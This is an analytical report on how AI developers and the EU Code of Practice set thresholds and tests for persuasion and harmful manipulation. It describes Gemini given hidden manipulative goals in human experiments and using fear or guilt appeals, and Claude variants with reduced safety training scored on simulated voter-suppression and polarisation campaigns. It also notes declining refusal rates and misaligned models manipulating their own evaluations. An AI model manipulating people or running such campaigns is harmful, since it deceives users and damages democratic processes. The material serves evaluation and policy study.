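In October 2025 OpenAI published results from two new tests of ChatGPT's default model. Both check whether the model's replies break OpenAI's rules, one for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and the other for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Another AI model grades the replies.

| Test | Acceptable replies, August version | Acceptable replies, October version |
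|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update that produced these gains. The August scores overstate how often ChatGPT went wrong in ordinary use, because the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. For the same reason, the improvement across all conversations must have been smaller than the improvement in the table. OpenAI ran the tests on the August version only after its release, so the results did not affect the decision to release it.

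These tests replace little of what OpenAI gave up. They measure whether the model follows a policy when a user is vulnerable, not how far it can change someone's beliefs. A model could pass both and still write excellent propaganda or talk an employee into revealing a password. The addendum also sets no score below which OpenAI must withhold a model. But the tests do cover a harm that the old category largely missed and that account bans cannot address.

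### Less testing, weaker promises or less protection

OpenAI now publishes less about how persuasive its models are. It may still be testing as much as before, since it says its research continues and it has no duty to report the results. Its release tests for harm to users have expanded, although it added tests for sycophancy only after the GPT-4o failure. As far as outsiders can see, OpenAI has retreated on testing for political persuasion and fraud, but it has not retreated on testing for emotional reliance.

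It is much clearer that OpenAI weakened its commitments. It gave up a release threshold, a regular rating and a named chain of responsibility, and put nothing equally specific in their place. Its leaders could have overridden the old commitments, but employees and journalists could then have pointed to the broken rule. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework lists harmful manipulation again, but estimates severity and probability only for the other three risks. Not every part of version 2 was a retreat. Even Mowshowitz, who judged the document a step backwards overall, approved of its revised biological and chemical thresholds and its fuller account of safeguards.

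There is little evidence that people became less safe in April 2025. The persuasion category is not known to have held back a product, and OpenAI was already investigating misuse while the category existed. Some of the protection also remains through other categories, because a model that crosses the High threshold in any of them needs strong security against theft, which keeps its persuasive abilities from foreign propagandists too.

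Any loss of protection would come with later models. If a model would once have rated High, OpenAI could now release it to everyone without first showing that its safeguards worked. Because the company has abandoned the scale, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra would have reached High.

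## Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind set its threshold on 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. The threshold appears in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a policy built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is the point at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Manipulation has one CCL, in the misuse group, alongside those for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

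### The wording of the level

A model reaches the threshold if it is manipulative enough "to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen through interactions with the model and be likely to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Google DeepMind kept this wording in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026. In both versions, it labels the level "exploratory" and warns that the level may change substantially, because research into manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the level, didn't mention that it was exploratory.

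Although Google DeepMind calls its manipulation level exploratory, a model that reaches it must go through the same review as one that reaches the level for cyberattacks. In version 3.0, the company also used the label for its misalignment levels, which concerned models that might undermine human control. Those levels had no consequences, and the company said they were only illustrations, with no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. It made no such exception for manipulation. Version 3.1 reorganised the misalignment levels, and manipulation is now the only risk with an exploratory level.

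### What the definition covers

Google DeepMind doesn't define "systematically" or "substantially", or give a figure for either. Presumably a systematic change is one that the model can produce reliably in many people, and a substantial one is more than a slight shift on an opinion scale.

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs. Google DeepMind's definition is narrower because the model must also change what people do. A chatbot that made people doubt a vaccine would meet this requirement only if some of them then refused the dose.

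The framework doesn't list the "identified" contexts either. When assessing Gemini 3 Pro, the company focused on areas where its own experts thought severe harm was most likely. Its published experiments cover public policy, finance and health. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran them, suggest that mental health, companionship and romance may also matter.

The level excludes much political propaganda because the change must come through interactions with the model. If an influence operation uses Gemini to write thousands of posts, the people who read them never talk to Gemini. The level would cover a chatbot that a propagandist sets up to argue with voters. It also assumes that someone is misusing the model, so it fits poorly with a case like the flattering GPT-4o update, where the training was at fault.

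Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 50,000 deaths counts as 50 expected deaths. Harm is "additional" if it exceeds what would happen without generative AI. This strict baseline guards against the "risk creep" that results from comparing each model only with the last.

Google DeepMind takes a broader view of harm than OpenAI. Its threat modelling for Gemini 3 Pro included damage to democracy, which doesn't count by itself under OpenAI's definition. But unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind sets no figure for "severe scale", and it doesn't say how much damage to democracy would be severe.

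Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind set them for CBRN weapons and misalignment, and said it might add others. It set none for manipulation, so a model that could cause significant but not severe harm by manipulating people crosses no threshold.

### From early warning to release

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against its CCLs before first releasing it outside the company, though it may exempt a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if they are materially more capable and the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

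The assessment centres on early warning evaluations, which test for the specific dangers the company has identified. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power to show what other people could build with it. Each CCL has an alert threshold slightly below it, in case a model reaches the CCL before the next assessment. According to Google DeepMind, an alert threshold may draw on expert judgement and other information as well as test results.

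When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts if necessary, and prepare a response plan. Most plans add safeguards. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may instead change the alert threshold. This can be sensible when the threshold was too low, but it also allows the company to raise the threshold after a model has crossed it.

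In cybersecurity, for example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and passed the alert threshold. The company then tested the model on 13 harder challenges that simulated complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none from start to finish, so the company concluded that it was below the CCL but kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

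If the evidence can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, the company adds safeguards as though it had. For a misuse risk such as manipulation, these may include further safety training, monitoring, identity checks and action against accounts. Staff must also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. The model can't go on general release until an internal governance body accepts it. After release, monitoring may lead staff to revise and resubmit the safety case.

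When Google DeepMind judges whether its safeguards are adequate, it may consider how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. If a competitor already offers an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind can argue that its own would add little risk. This weakens the strict baseline in the definition, because a competitor's release can make a dangerous model easier to approve.

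### Security and slow harm

Google DeepMind also recommends a level of security for models that reach each CCL, because anyone who steals a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards. The levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. For manipulation, the company recommended level 2 in 2025 and "2+" in 2026, when it made the same change for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, through measures such as background checks and a 24-hour response team. The company recommends level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that fully automate it.

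Google DeepMind justifies the moderate security level for manipulation by citing the "lower velocity" of the harm and society's ability to defend itself against large-scale misuse. It sees both as reasons against security measures that would substantially hinder innovation.

This reasoning works better for misuse of Google's own services than for theft. Google can use the extra time to find and close a propagandist's account, but after a theft the time helps only society's other defences, which the company doesn't describe. Level 2+ also isn't designed to stop the intelligence services of powerful states, which would have an obvious use for a manipulative model. But some of these states may have capable models of their own, which would make a theft matter less.

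OpenAI sets a threshold only where the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable, and persuasion may not have met that criterion. Google DeepMind considers how quickly the harm would occur only after it has decided to set a threshold, when it chooses how much security to recommend. It still tests for manipulation and requires a safety case from any model that reaches the threshold.

Google DeepMind has the better argument on testing. The slowness of a harm is a better reason to release a model than to skip testing it. A company can respond after release only if it knows the harm is happening, and testing beforehand helps it know what to look for. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers also costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

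### The March 2026 experiments

Akbulut and colleagues published Google DeepMind's method for measuring manipulation in March 2026, along with results for Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments across three topics and three countries, with 10,101 people from online crowd-working platforms. Of these, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges. In every conversation, Gemini had a hidden goal of moving the person towards one side, so it was not behaving like an ordinary assistant. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative techniques with half of this group. With the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

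Participants then gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the favoured side moved further toward that side, and as flipped if someone on the opposite side crossed the midpoint.

They also measured behaviour, using one free action and one that involved money. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to consult an adviser and whether to invest a small bonus in the same way. In health, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask to see a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial pack. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

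| Topic | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Action at no cost | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups above the cards | Both AI groups above the cards | Both AI groups above the cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both AI groups above the cards, and highest with manipulative instructions | Both AI groups above the cards | No significant difference | Both AI groups above the cards |
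| Health | AI without manipulative instructions below the cards | AI with manipulative instructions above both other groups | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The researchers suggest that conversation helped people understand the funds' technical details, which would be a benign reason for Gemini's success there. In health, participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because of its safety training. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they were presented as reviews by other people.

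In public policy, Gemini was no more successful with manipulative instructions than without them. Either manipulation added little to ordinary argument, or some techniques worked while others put people off. This complicates a threshold for "manipulative capabilities", because much of the measured effect may come from legitimate persuasion.

The results also varied by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy experiments, participants in India were more likely to take both kinds of action, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Testing in only one country could therefore miss a danger in another.

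To measure propensity, or how often Gemini tried to manipulate people, the researchers used another AI model to check the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. Although the instruction more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, it did not make Gemini more persuasive on policy.

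Some techniques may even backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as Gemini encouraged them to in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when Gemini turned them against another group or made them distrust their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used fear or guilt with people who were already resisting. But they suggest that developers still need trials with people, because counting a model's manipulative replies doesn't show how effective the model is.

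Google DeepMind has released the materials for the experiments so that others can repeat them. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The researchers could not ethically cause participants serious harm, so they tested small decisions as a sign of larger risks. The company is now looking for ethical ways to study deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to test audio, video and AI agents.

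### From experiment to verdict

Google DeepMind had already used an earlier form of this experiment to assess Gemini 3 Pro before its release in November 2025. The company recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom. Of these, 189 read cards and 421 talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use.

The company expresses the effect as an odds ratio. Suppose 20 out of 100 people sign a petition after reading the cards. Their odds of signing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 30 out of 100 people sign after talking to the model, their odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing 0.43 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the model had the same effect as the cards.

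Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the cards on most measures. The company found no significant difference between the two models and reported that the results "did not near alert thresholds". It therefore judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL. The model crossed an alert threshold only in cybersecurity.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade. Google DeepMind gave this finding less weight because the CCL concerns misuse. Someone who wants to manipulate people will tell the model to do so, so how well the manipulation works matters more than how often the model uses these techniques. The company promised to keep monitoring the behaviour and to explore further safeguards.

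Outside tests of Gemini have had mixed results. Independent testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. But the research organisation FAR.AI, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reported that Gemini had become worse on its test while GPT and Claude had improved. The test measures how often a model agrees to argue for a harmful or conspiratorial position, not whether the argument persuades anyone.

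The phrase "did not near" makes the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro sound stronger than it is. The participants all lived in one country, and the larger study later found big differences between countries. The sample was also too small to detect modest changes. Even with 421 people for each model, the test would more often than not miss an increase from 30% to 35% in the share who changed their minds. And finding that a model is no more manipulative than its predecessor doesn't show how it compares with the definition's baseline, a world without generative AI.

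The hardest step is inferring severe harm from an odds ratio. Nobody can estimate how many deaths to expect from the share of people who sign a petition. Google DeepMind says it allows a safety margin for such uncertainty, but it hasn't published the calculation.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) spends about eleven pages on its assessment against the manipulation CCL, compared with about five for CBRN weapons and two for cyberattacks. Independent testers also examined the model. However, the chapter on misuse safeguards includes tests only for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Because a model at the manipulation CCL would need evidence that its safeguards against manipulation worked, the omission suggests that Argon had not reached that level, though it is little evidence of whether the model had reached the lower alert threshold.

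Google has since released Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of outside safety tests, lists a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. If these models come from the same original training run as Argon, the framework requires a new manipulation assessment only when their abilities have grown enough to cast doubt on the earlier verdict.

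### Whether the level binds Google

Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation level may seem non-binding because it is exploratory and its alert threshold is unpublished. The company chooses the contexts and tests, judges the results and can revise the level. An outsider who measured a large effect could not show that Gemini had crossed the alert threshold. The company may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others give similar models. Google DeepMind says its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them, and METR found no other developer with a threshold for manipulation.

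But the level has already led Google DeepMind to test for manipulation and publish its results, including the unwelcome one that Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative techniques than its predecessor. Other researchers can now run the same experiment on Gemini or a competing model, and could notice a sudden jump in persuasive power without knowing the alert threshold.

A threshold can also affect what a company does without being public. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind gave no numerical alert threshold for cyberattacks either, but it responded when the model crossed that threshold. The company is also willing to restrict a release. In September 2026, it said it would withhold Argon from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Judging by the safeguards the company tested, manipulation may have had no part in that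 decision.

Outsiders can also understand the cyber verdict more easily, because a model that can't complete any of 13 simulated attacks is clearly still short of the threshold. Manipulation has no equivalent test. Without a published figure, Google DeepMind could decide what counts as a substantial change after seeing the results, and a company under pressure to launch would have a reason to set the figure high. The level therefore pressures the company to keep measuring manipulation but does much less to restrain a release.

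Google DeepMind could fix much of this by announcing before each test which contexts it will examine and what odds ratio would trigger an alert. The figure would have to be provisional because the research is at an early stage, but the company could publish and explain any revisions. It has little reason to keep the figure secret, since knowing it would not help anyone manipulate people.

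## Anthropic's exclusion of persuasion from its scaling policy

Anthropic has not included persuasion among the thresholds in any of the nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy published since September 2023. It explained the omission in a footnote for part of that time but later removed the footnote. Anthropic has begun to test how well its models can run influence operations, and it now lists harmful manipulation in a separate document written to meet legal requirements.

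### Direct damage only

Anthropic (2023) limited version 1.0 of its scaling policy to catastrophic risks, which it defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy covered only damage that an AI model directly caused and that could not have happened without it. Anthropic called harm arising through "broader societal processes" important but outside the policy's scope, and it left misinformation to its other safety work.

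Three months later OpenAI adopted nearly the same figures but included persuasion. The two companies differed over indirect harm. If a model swayed an election and people later died because of what governments, armies or crowds did, Anthropic's definition excluded those deaths.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy might still have covered some persuasion. It called for stricter safeguards on any model that substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, including by making an attack cheaper or enabling a new kind. A model that helped a terrorist talk a laboratory worker into handing over a pathogen could arguably have met that description. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, introduced thresholds for specific capabilities, but none for persuasion.

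### The footnote

Anthropic explained the exclusion in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect two weeks before OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. This version set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. In a footnote to its account of how it chose them, Anthropic recognised "the potential risks of highly persuasive AI models". It said it was consulting experts, but believed the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments".

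The footnote is probably older than version 2.1, because Anthropic's changelog for that version covers only the weapons thresholds, the research thresholds and a promise to reconsider all thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards. Anthropic most likely wrote the footnote for version 2.0, when it first drew up the list.

Version 2.1 also had an intermediate list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but whose thresholds Anthropic could not yet define. The only entry was cyber operations. Anthropic promised to consult experts on them, run specialised tests before or after each release, and document any notable results. It also hoped to publish updates about every six months.

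Persuasion seems to have been a natural second entry, since Anthropic complained that nobody understood it well enough. The company may have felt that it knew what a destructive cyberattack looked like and needed only to identify the point at which a model's help became dangerous. It may have been less sure what catastrophe persuasion would cause. It did not explain why it treated the two differently. It had started to measure persuasion, and the policy links to its research on how persuasive its models are. Anthropic acknowledged the risk only in a footnote and did not promise to test for it or report on it.

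### What remains in version 3.4

The persuasion footnote is missing from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and is the newest version in METR's *Published company policies*. Version 2.2, in May 2025, changed only a security footnote, so Anthropic probably removed the persuasion footnote when it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026.

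The changelog at the end of version 3.4 goes back to 2023 and never mentions persuasion. Its entry for version 3.0 records a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a summary. The later entries concern biological weapons, automated research, outside review and the handling of the company's risk reports. Anthropic does not report anywhere in the policy what it learned from the experts it was consulting in 2025.

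Version 3.4 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers models that help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Another threshold covers AI systems that are in a position to do great damage and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The last covers models that automate research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

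Version 3.4 mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do. Anthropic fears that such a model could manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence that developers use to judge whether it is safe. It therefore recommends that developers gather evidence that their models have no tendency to deceive or manipulate users. This recommendation does not cover a person who instructs an obedient model to manipulate someone else. OpenAI left a similar gap when it moved deception and social engineering into its research categories.

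Anthropic now gives only a general reason for what its scaling policy leaves out: it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Its usage policy and societal impacts research cover other concerns, and separate documents cover legal duties that go beyond the policy. In effect, Anthropic used to exclude persuasion because it was not understood well enough and now excludes it because it is not a priority, although the company has not announced such a change.

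The new definition of catastrophic risk makes the exclusion harder to justify. It drops the death toll, the dollar figure and the requirement of direct damage, and covers the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to humanity's existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A campaign that wrecked public trust in elections across many countries might well fit. Anthropic already accepts one indirect route to catastrophe. It includes automated research partly because rapid progress could upset the global balance of power.

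A persuasion threshold would also bind Anthropic less today than it would have in 2025. Under version 2.1, Anthropic could not deploy a model that had crossed a threshold until the required safeguards were in place. In version 3.4, it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations while competitors ignore them. Adding persuasion to the table would mainly require Anthropic to analyse the threat in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and to explain why the benefits of its models justify any remaining risk. Anthropic has promised to state in these reports how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, so it could explain there why it omits persuasion without changing the policy.

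### "Not yet understood" and "does not fit"

Research could remove the reason Anthropic gave in the footnote. Anthropic wrote "not yet" and "current commitments", which implied that it would reconsider once it knew more. Someone who wanted a persuasion threshold could develop a better test or show in detail how a persuasive model might lead to a catastrophe.

OpenAI's stated reason for excluding persuasion is that it does not fit the company's criteria, which does not include a call for more research. Better research could change that assessment only if persuasion failed a criterion that research could satisfy, and OpenAI has not said which criterion persuasion failed.

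Anthropic's position was more open but also vaguer. The company set no date for a decision, named nobody to make it and did not describe the evidence it was waiting for. Outsiders can at least argue about each of OpenAI's five criteria, but nobody can show that a capability is "sufficiently understood" without knowing what would be sufficient.

Poor understanding of persuasion risk is also a weak reason to do nothing, because it does not make the danger any smaller. It can justify a provisional threshold, or a period of study before Anthropic sets one. Google DeepMind set an exploratory threshold based on the same immature research, and Anthropic put cyber operations on a list for regular assessment.

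Researchers have since learned more about persuasion risk. Google DeepMind published its manipulation experiments in March 2026, and Anthropic began publishing tests of influence operations in April. By the footnote's reasoning, the case for including persuasion was stronger in July 2026 than in March 2025, but Anthropic still left it out when it revised the policy that July.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework

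Anthropic has instead included harmful manipulation in a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which came into force on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published on 19 December, introduced the framework for this purpose. The announcement did not include manipulation in its list of covered risks, which were cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems.

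On 23 July 2026 Anthropic repeated the December description of the framework almost word for word on its transparency website, but added "harmful manipulation" to the list. It gives no date for the addition. It may have amended the framework in the first half of 2026, or the framework may have covered manipulation from the start and the announcement, which was about a Californian law, may have omitted it. Either way, the most likely cause is the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. By 9 June Anthropic was already using the European term "systemic risk" for the areas the framework covers, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

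Anthropic says the framework sorts models into tiers for each risk and explains what safeguards apply. A manipulation tier would effectively be a capability threshold if models that reached it needed extra safeguards. But neither the December announcement nor the July account gives the manipulation tiers or the tests for placing a model in one.

Anthropic is much more open about biological weapons, for which the framework and the scaling policy share the same two thresholds. It defined both in the June card. It treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but judged that it had not reached the higher one, and admitted that this was far less obvious than for earlier models. Readers can disagree with that judgment because Anthropic stated the threshold and gave its evidence.

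Anthropic describes the scaling policy as its view of what best practice should be, even where the law requires less or something different, and the framework as its means of complying with the law. Given this division, it evidently assesses manipulation because regulators require it to, and has not concluded that a responsible developer would voluntarily set a manipulation threshold.

The legal document may still be more durable. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026, and at some point it removed the persuasion footnote without comment. When Anthropic welcomed the Californian law, it argued that legislation prevents developers from quietly dropping their safety practices once models become more capable or competition grows. The same argument supports a legal duty to assess manipulation, though that duty seems to come from Europe and would last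 only as long as the European rules do.

### Tests of influence campaigns

Anthropic's most relevant published evidence comes from a test of whether a model can run an influence operation by itself. Anthropic introduced the test in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary of that model's system card. It has since repeated the test on several models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, explains the method and compares four of them.

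The model works as an agent, taking many actions in sequence rather than just answering a single request. It has access to a simulated social media platform, where simulated moderators and opponents get in its way and no real people see the posts.

Anthropic gives the model two assignments. In the first, it has to use a fake grassroots movement to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate. In the second, it has to find divisions between groups within a country and inflame them with emotional messages. The model attempts each assignment nine times, three times at each of three levels of resistance from the platform. Anthropic scores the work against 70 fixed criteria and reports the average share that the model met.

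Like OpenAI, Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version of each model, with reduced safety training, to see what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. The released versions refused both assignments almost immediately.

| Model (helpful-only version) | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
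| Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% |

In the voter suppression scenario, Opus 4.8 met about 51 of the 70 criteria on average, compared with about 40 for Opus 4.7. With only nine attempts per scenario, small differences may be due to chance, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 each outscored the other in one scenario. Opus 4.8's lead is less likely to be due to chance, because it outscored every other model by at least eight percentage points in both scenarios.

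Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 would need substantial human direction for many steps in a real operation. It had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview, which it found could not effectively manage networks of fake identities or coordinate message delivery without help. Independent evaluators agreed with that assessment. Anthropic tested Opus 5 for the same ability in July and has also tested Mythos 5.1.

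Opus 4.8 improved mostly because it recovered better from setbacks and was less likely to give up when the simulated platform obstructed it. The improvement had little to do with persuasion, since Anthropic found a negligible difference in the quality of the model's writing. OpenAI's 2023 persuasion scale, which rated only a model's messages, would probably not have detected the change.

Because the test has no human audience, it also cannot show how much damage a campaign would do. A model could meet all 70 criteria without changing anyone's mind. Google DeepMind's experiments involve real people but do not test whether a model could organise a campaign. The danger of an AI-run influence operation depends on both persuasion and organisation, and neither company has published a test that combines them.

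The Opus 4.8 results also show a problem with judging models by their general ability. Anthropic considered Opus 4.8 weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which helped it conclude that the new model added little to the catastrophic risks in the scaling policy. But Opus 4.8 scored about 13 percentage points higher than Mythos Preview in each influence operations scenario. A developer that skipped the test because it had already assessed a stronger model would have missed the increase.

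### What the test is for

In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says the test is meant to determine whether a model could run an operation well enough to "meaningfully uplift a malicious actor". Developers ask the same question when they set thresholds for biological weapons. But Anthropic doesn't specify what score would indicate meaningful uplift, and it reports the results in a chapter on the safety of AI agents, separately from the evaluations it runs under the scaling policy.

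The test is still useful because it indicates how much depends on the model's refusals. If the helpful-only version were very bad at running campaigns, a jailbreak would matter little. As its scores rise, an operator who bypasses the refusals gains more, and Anthropic has more reason to invest in monitoring.

Investigators can also use the results to decide where to concentrate. If models are getting better at recovering after a social network suspends their accounts, suspensions will do less to stop a campaign. Closing the operator's account with Anthropic would then be more valuable, because it removes the model from the campaign.

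The immediate refusals offer limited reassurance, because both assignments blatantly violate Anthropic's usage policy, as the company says, and someone running a real campaign would have every reason to make the work look innocent. In a separate test of harmful computer-use tasks, such as unauthorised data collection and the distribution of harmful content, Opus 4.8 refused 81.7% without additional safeguards, down from 89.3% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed the decline largely to the model's greater willingness to start a task without asking whether the purpose might be harmful, which could also help an influence campaign.

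Anthropic could also use the test to help decide whether to release a model. It said in the June card that outside evaluations under the compliance framework inform its judgements about systemic risks and its launch decisions. The framework now covers harmful manipulation, so a high score on the test could influence both. However, the Opus 4.8 card's account of the test does not mention the framework or assign the model to a tier.

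Anthropic's handling of cyberattacks shows that it will restrict a model over a risk that has no threshold in its scaling policy. The policy's table includes neither cyberattacks nor persuasion. Yet in June the company limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners who defend important software, and released Fable 5 to the public, which is the same model with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It could do the same with a model that was unusually good at influence operations.

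But Anthropic's cyber restrictions followed years of work on a danger it had singled out for regular assessment, and it has made no comparable promise about persuasion. The voter suppression score rose by 16 points between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and in its account of the test Anthropic reported the increase but announced no new safeguard against influence operations. If a later model met all 70 criteria, the scaling policy would not require a response, so any such requirement would have to come from the compliance framework.

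## Harmful manipulation in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It doesn't explain in detail how to assess these risks, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice that does.

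The *Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 10 July 2025. A company that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the safety chapter with six vice-chairs. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta declined, but the Act still applies to it, so it must demonstrate compliance another way.

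### What counts as harmful manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The definition covers influence "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through deception, persuasion or individually tailored messages. Signatories must pay particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect. According to the Code, such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

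The definition therefore covers both mass influence and the manipulation of a few powerful people. It would include a model that could sway millions of voters or one that could talk an official into giving up a military secret.

The Code's definition of harmful manipulation is broader than Google DeepMind's threshold, which requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour through interactions with the model. Under the Code, a change in either is enough, and the victims need not interact with the model, so the definition covers propaganda posts that a model writes for other people to read. The Code also sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

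The definition fits less well when the person at risk is an ordinary user and nobody is directing the manipulation, as with the flattering GPT-4o update, because "targeting" suggests a deliberate choice of victim. The Code could still cover such harm, since signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, and its examples include risks to public mental health.

The glossary defines deception but not persuasion, distortion or manipulation. Because the Code lists persuasion as a means of harmful manipulation, even an honest campaign might qualify if it "distorted" beliefs, and each company has to decide for itself what counts as distortion.

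### The dispute over the drafts

The experts changed their treatment of political influence in every draft. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the first draft required companies to treat large-scale disinformation and misinformation as systemic risks. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) instead listed "large-scale, harmful manipulation", with election interference as an example. It also made large-scale illegal discrimination a mandatory risk.

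The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced the new draft on 11 March 2025. The draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, along with risks to democratic processes. Two weeks later, current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and said the Act made it compulsory to assess risks to democracy and fundamental rights.

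The third draft treated harmful manipulation as one of four mandatory risks, according to Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), which the AI company published two days later. The lawmakers objected to the downgrading of a wider group of risks, some of which involve elections but require no special skill at persuasion. For example, they feared that AI companies might adopt extreme political positions and distort European elections. A popular chatbot with a political slant could do that even if it argued no better than its rivals.

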